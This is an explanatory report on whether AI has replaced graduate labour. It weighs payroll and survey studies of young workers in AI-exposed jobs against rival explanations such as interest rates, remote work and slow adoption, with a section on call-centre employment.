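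Safety work can also make companies release models less often. In the theoretical part of their paper, Zhang and colleagues treat evaluation and safety work as part of the fixed cost of each release. When that cost rises, a company waits until it has a bigger improvement to offer. If only one company bears the cost, its rivals gain customers while it waits. A requirement on every developer would space out all their releases and remove much of the penalty for being careful.

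They also conclude that competition leads companies to invest too little in better models. But their calculation counts only the companies' profits, the gains to their customers and the cost of computing. It leaves out any harm to other people from models released too early, which is the main reason to worry about deployment pressure.

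## How fast AI has replaced graduate labour so far

Four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists looking for evidence that AI is replacing human work have found no general loss of jobs. Many agree that young people are struggling to get hired in the occupations where AI is most useful, but they disagree about whether AI is the cause.

### What three explanations predict

Replacement may have been slow for at least three reasons. Suppose a law firm employs 100 junior lawyers who spend half their time drafting documents and half with clients and in court.

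If task structure limits replacement, AI takes over the drafting and the firm needs perhaps 50 juniors for the same amount of work. Replacement then levels off because the firm still needs people for the remaining tasks, however good AI drafting becomes.

If AI's capability is what limits replacement, its drafts are not yet good enough to use. Replacement would then change little until a better model comes out, and jump when it does.

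If slow adoption is what limits replacement, AI is already good enough to do the work, but firms take years to approve the software, rewrite their procedures and wait for people to leave. Replacement would then rise steadily, regardless of which models come out in the meantime.

These predictions can overlap. A jump after a new release would also fit an explanation based on task structure, because in Gans and Goldfarb's model steady progress in AI can change a job suddenly.

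### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people do in half the time.

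Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 against 110, with November 2022 as 100). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample.

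The 19 per cent shortfall is measured relative to employment in other jobs, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs that went to machines. Suppose 100 young people work in each kind of job, and ten move from exposed jobs to the others. The counts become 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, though nobody is out of work. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

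The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, and base pay hardly changed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

Other researchers also find that young workers have fallen behind, though by different amounts. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records that link workers to their employers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same records and the Current Population Survey of households.

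| Source | Data | Comparison | Shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls, to June 2026 | People of the same age in less exposed occupations | 19% |
| Tucker | Employer records, 10 quarters after ChatGPT | Less exposed industries | 12% |
| Meng and Chen | Employer records, to the end of 2025 | Less exposed industries, and workers aged 35 to 44 | 16% |
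| Meng and Chen | Household survey, to September 2026 | Less exposed occupations, and workers aged 30 to 49 | 12%, or 2% by another method |

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that hurts young graduates can look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap among young workers was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. They note that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The two figures are therefore better read as a range.

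The gap also doesn't clearly reflect what happened to graduates. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent do, it fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The pattern that looks most like an effect of AI is therefore clearest in jobs that few graduates do, so the 19 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much graduate labour AI has replaced.

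The payroll sample may not represent the whole country either. It has too many large firms, and between 2022 and 2024 its gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points, against 2 points in a large government survey. The two gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, where both exceeded 20 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey may explain part of the difference.

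### Graduates looking for work in summer 2026

If AI had closed the usual routes into work, new graduates should have struggled most in the summer of 2026, when firms were using AI more than ever. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this with Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. It compares June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in these three months than in the rest of the year.

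The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not started looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

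Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with a shortfall in exposed jobs. As TechSpot notes, a company can cut entry-level hiring in one field without raising unemployment if people find work elsewhere or stop looking. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that even if the entire decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The household survey also reaches few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment.

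Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in summer 2026 in occupations that people can do remotely, which points to one of several possible explanations that do not involve AI.

### The reversal of 2019

For decades, recent American graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker. In mid-2010 their unemployment rate was around 7 per cent, when the national rate was close to 10. Using a 12-month average, Olson (2026) found in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that this advantage disappeared in February 2019. Recent graduates have had the higher rate ever since, and by early 2026 it was 5.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for all workers.

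Generative AI cannot have caused the reversal, which happened more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Olson cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that young graduates' advantage in finding jobs has been fading since about 2000. Beaudry and colleagues date the fall in demand for cognitive skill to the same time.

Young people without degrees still had an unemployment rate of 7.2 per cent, higher than that of new graduates, so the reversal does not mean that a degree has become a handicap. The average worker is older and more experienced than a new graduate, and a degree used to make up for that difference. The longer trend means that researchers cannot attribute the whole gap to AI, though it does not rule out a later effect.

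### Interest rates and weak hiring

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) think most of the recent deterioration in AI-exposed jobs has an ordinary economic cause. Their paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. The risk began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Once the paper allowed for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release added almost nothing.

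Unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who often have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles. They found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that these gaps again opened before ChatGPT's release. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* also cites the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades as a cause.

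The Stanford economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much. Their August paper adds that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and that the gap continued to widen after rates had peaked and begun to fall. The second argument is stronger, because the first relies on a measure of sensitivity that comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. That measure may miss how higher rates affected software companies and other office employers.

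Tucker's estimate falls between the two positions. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline until mid-2025, but it does not explain how quickly hiring fell in the most exposed industries after ChatGPT's release. That speed is also hard to attribute to AI. Employ America, a policy group, cites a government survey in which only 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2023, almost a year after the release.

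Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to think it could automate more office work, but did not change their hiring plans. This is some evidence against the idea that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon.

Young workers also tend to lose ground in exposed jobs whenever hiring is weak. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure rankings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, and found shortfalls of about 15 and 18 per cent, close to the recent 16. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, whereas recently their numbers have held up, and the American economy has not been in recession since ChatGPT came out. These differences make the recent shortfall harder to attribute to another slump, but the earlier recessions show that a gap of this size can occur without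 AI.

Weak hiring has affected office work as a whole. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would imply, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. That would be a generous upper limit on the jobs lost to AI. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

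### Remote work

Remote work increased about fourfold in the United States after the pandemic began, and may make employers less willing to hire people who need training. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 per cent in 2017–19 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–25, while it fell slightly for more experienced graduates. The rise was concentrated in occupations that people can do remotely. They estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise, or about 0.4 percentage points.

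At one large company, employees who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and young employees benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and more once they reopened, except into teams whose members worked in different places.

The Harvard economist David Deming also suspects that remote work contributed to the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out.

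Remote work and AI are hard to separate because they affect many of the same office jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points. They also cite Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler's study of online profiles and job advertisements, in which remote work accounted for much more. Remote work jumped in 2020 and then stayed high, so it better explains a lasting gap than one that was still widening in 2026.

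### Call centres

Call centres ought to be among the easiest places to replace people. The work happens on a phone or screen, managers already measure it, and chatbots can answer many of the questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after more than a decade without such a fall, and the latest drop is the steepest. The decline began in rich countries.

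Employment in Philippine contact centres and related office services is still growing. The industry association says they added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 per cent to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also reported that overseas call centres were expanding, and quoted Slok's view that AI was helping them do so.

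Both sets of figures can be right, because companies may be moving work from expensive countries to the Philippines while the world total declines. The association's figure also includes other office services, so it could rise even as the number of people answering calls falls. The association has lowered its 2028 employment target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Straits Times columnist J.C. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an overambitious target, since the new one still requires growth of about 4 per cent a year.

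A study that Punongbayan cites found that AI assistance let support staff resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, with the largest gains for beginners. If every call centre in the world achieved this and the number of calls stayed the same, employment would fall by 13 per cent. It has fallen by less than half as much, so many centres have not yet adopted the technology, customers are getting in touch more often, or both. We cannot tell from the falling headcounts which matters more.

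### AI use within jobs

If task structure limits replacement, people should lose work where AI can do most of a job and keep it where AI does only part. Freelance writing is the clearest example of a job AI can mostly do, because a client who buys an article has no other use for the writer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. These effects came quickly and from a model far weaker than today's, but they were small.

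Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Working with AI had no clear link to employment growth among the young and went with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Claude's users may not be typical, and Claude itself classified the conversations. Meng and Chen found a similar but imprecise pattern in survey data.

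Evidence from inside firms also suggests that task structure matters. Meng and Chen cite research by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who found that firms need fewer people in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average, but that the drop is smaller when those tasks are concentrated in one part of the job. We should expect this if workers spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. Meng and Chen also cite a study in which firms that adopted Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

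In Danish workplaces that support chatbots, nearly everyone now uses them, but a study cited by Frank and colleagues found no measurable effect on earnings. If slow adoption were the only limit on AI's effects, those effects should be visible in such workplaces. However, the study may have observed only the effect of giving employees chatbots, which is a much smaller change than reorganising their work around AI.

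Some employers seem to have replaced people too soon. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that employers are asking nearly 20 per cent of the American workers they replaced with AI to come back. This suggests that the jobs included tasks the employers had overlooked, or that the AI was less capable than they had hoped. The figure also implies that most of the replacements have lasted so far.

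### Where the missing graduates went

If firms have stopped hiring some graduates for jobs exposed to AI, they may be working below their level. The evidence for this is indirect. Young people's employment grew in less exposed occupations, and the New York Fed's underemployment rate is about two points higher than at the end of 2023. But EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years. EPI also found that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause.

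Call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs seem to move to similar or lower-level work. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 per cent of them reached technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many of the job changers would have moved without AI, so we cannot tell how many it displaced.

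Frank and colleagues used university syllabuses to measure how much of each student's course covered things that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the more exposed courses found their first jobs faster than others, and earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. We would expect the opposite if AI had made their training worthless. However, the study covers people who graduated by 2024, so it provides little evidence about those who have entered the job market since.

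*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure to AI by what people studied, using the jobs that graduates of each subject held before generative AI spread. This is a better way to find out whether AI pushes graduates into lower-level jobs than sorting people by their current job, which would count a computing graduate who ends up in a shop as a worker in a less exposed job.

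### Which explanation fits

If AI caused the whole gap in the payroll data, the gap's steady growth is what we would expect from adoption lag. The shortfall among young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, whereas it should have levelled off if task structure were already the limit. According to Frank and colleagues, the length of task that AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. That is roughly a twelvefold increase over those 11 months, yet the gap widened no faster than before.

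A smooth employment curve is weak evidence against a sudden change in hiring, however, because employment responds slowly. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers, 40 per cent of whom leave each year, and it hires 40 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 32 a year, it has 92 young workers after one year, 87 after two and 84 after three, and settles at 80. Hiring is then 40 per cent of the young workforce again, which is how Tucker can find that the hiring rate has largely recovered although employment has not.

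In this example, the shortfall is about 15 per cent after 32 months, the time from ChatGPT's release to July 2025. It grows by only about two points in the next 11 months, while the actual shortfall grew by four. The gap between those two figures is smaller if fewer workers leave each year, but it suggests that firms cut hiring further after their initial response. Firms taking time to adopt AI would explain that better than a single shock, whether from ChatGPT or from interest rates.

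Experienced workers fit the task-structure explanation better. Their jobs depend more on knowledge gained through practice, and their employment has grown in occupations that rely heavily on it. AI seems to take over part of the work firms used to give beginners and leave the rest to people who already know the job. This pattern could also reflect an early stage of adoption, since it is easier for firms to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone.

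Capability is the hardest explanation to judge. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, most of the shortfall came before AI could have caused it, and employment should have fallen faster in 2026. But neither the payroll data to June nor graduate unemployment that summer shows a change in trend.

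That is a short test, because firms had only about six months to respond. Much stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6.2 in November, and no employment study discussed here covers the period after September 2026. An AI company that writes most of its code with its own models can switch to a new one in days, but a hospital or an insurer may take years. The full effect of the current models could therefore still be ahead.

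The adoption explanation also doesn't show where the climb will stop. Replacement that will level off at a tenth of graduate jobs can look the same in its early years as replacement that will reach half. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that firms' adoption of AI has accelerated, but unevenly across the economy. Researchers could therefore compare firms that adopted the same model at different times. If early adopters stopped cutting junior jobs after a few years while models kept improving, task structure would be the limit. Model capability would be the limit if the same firms made further cuts with each new model.
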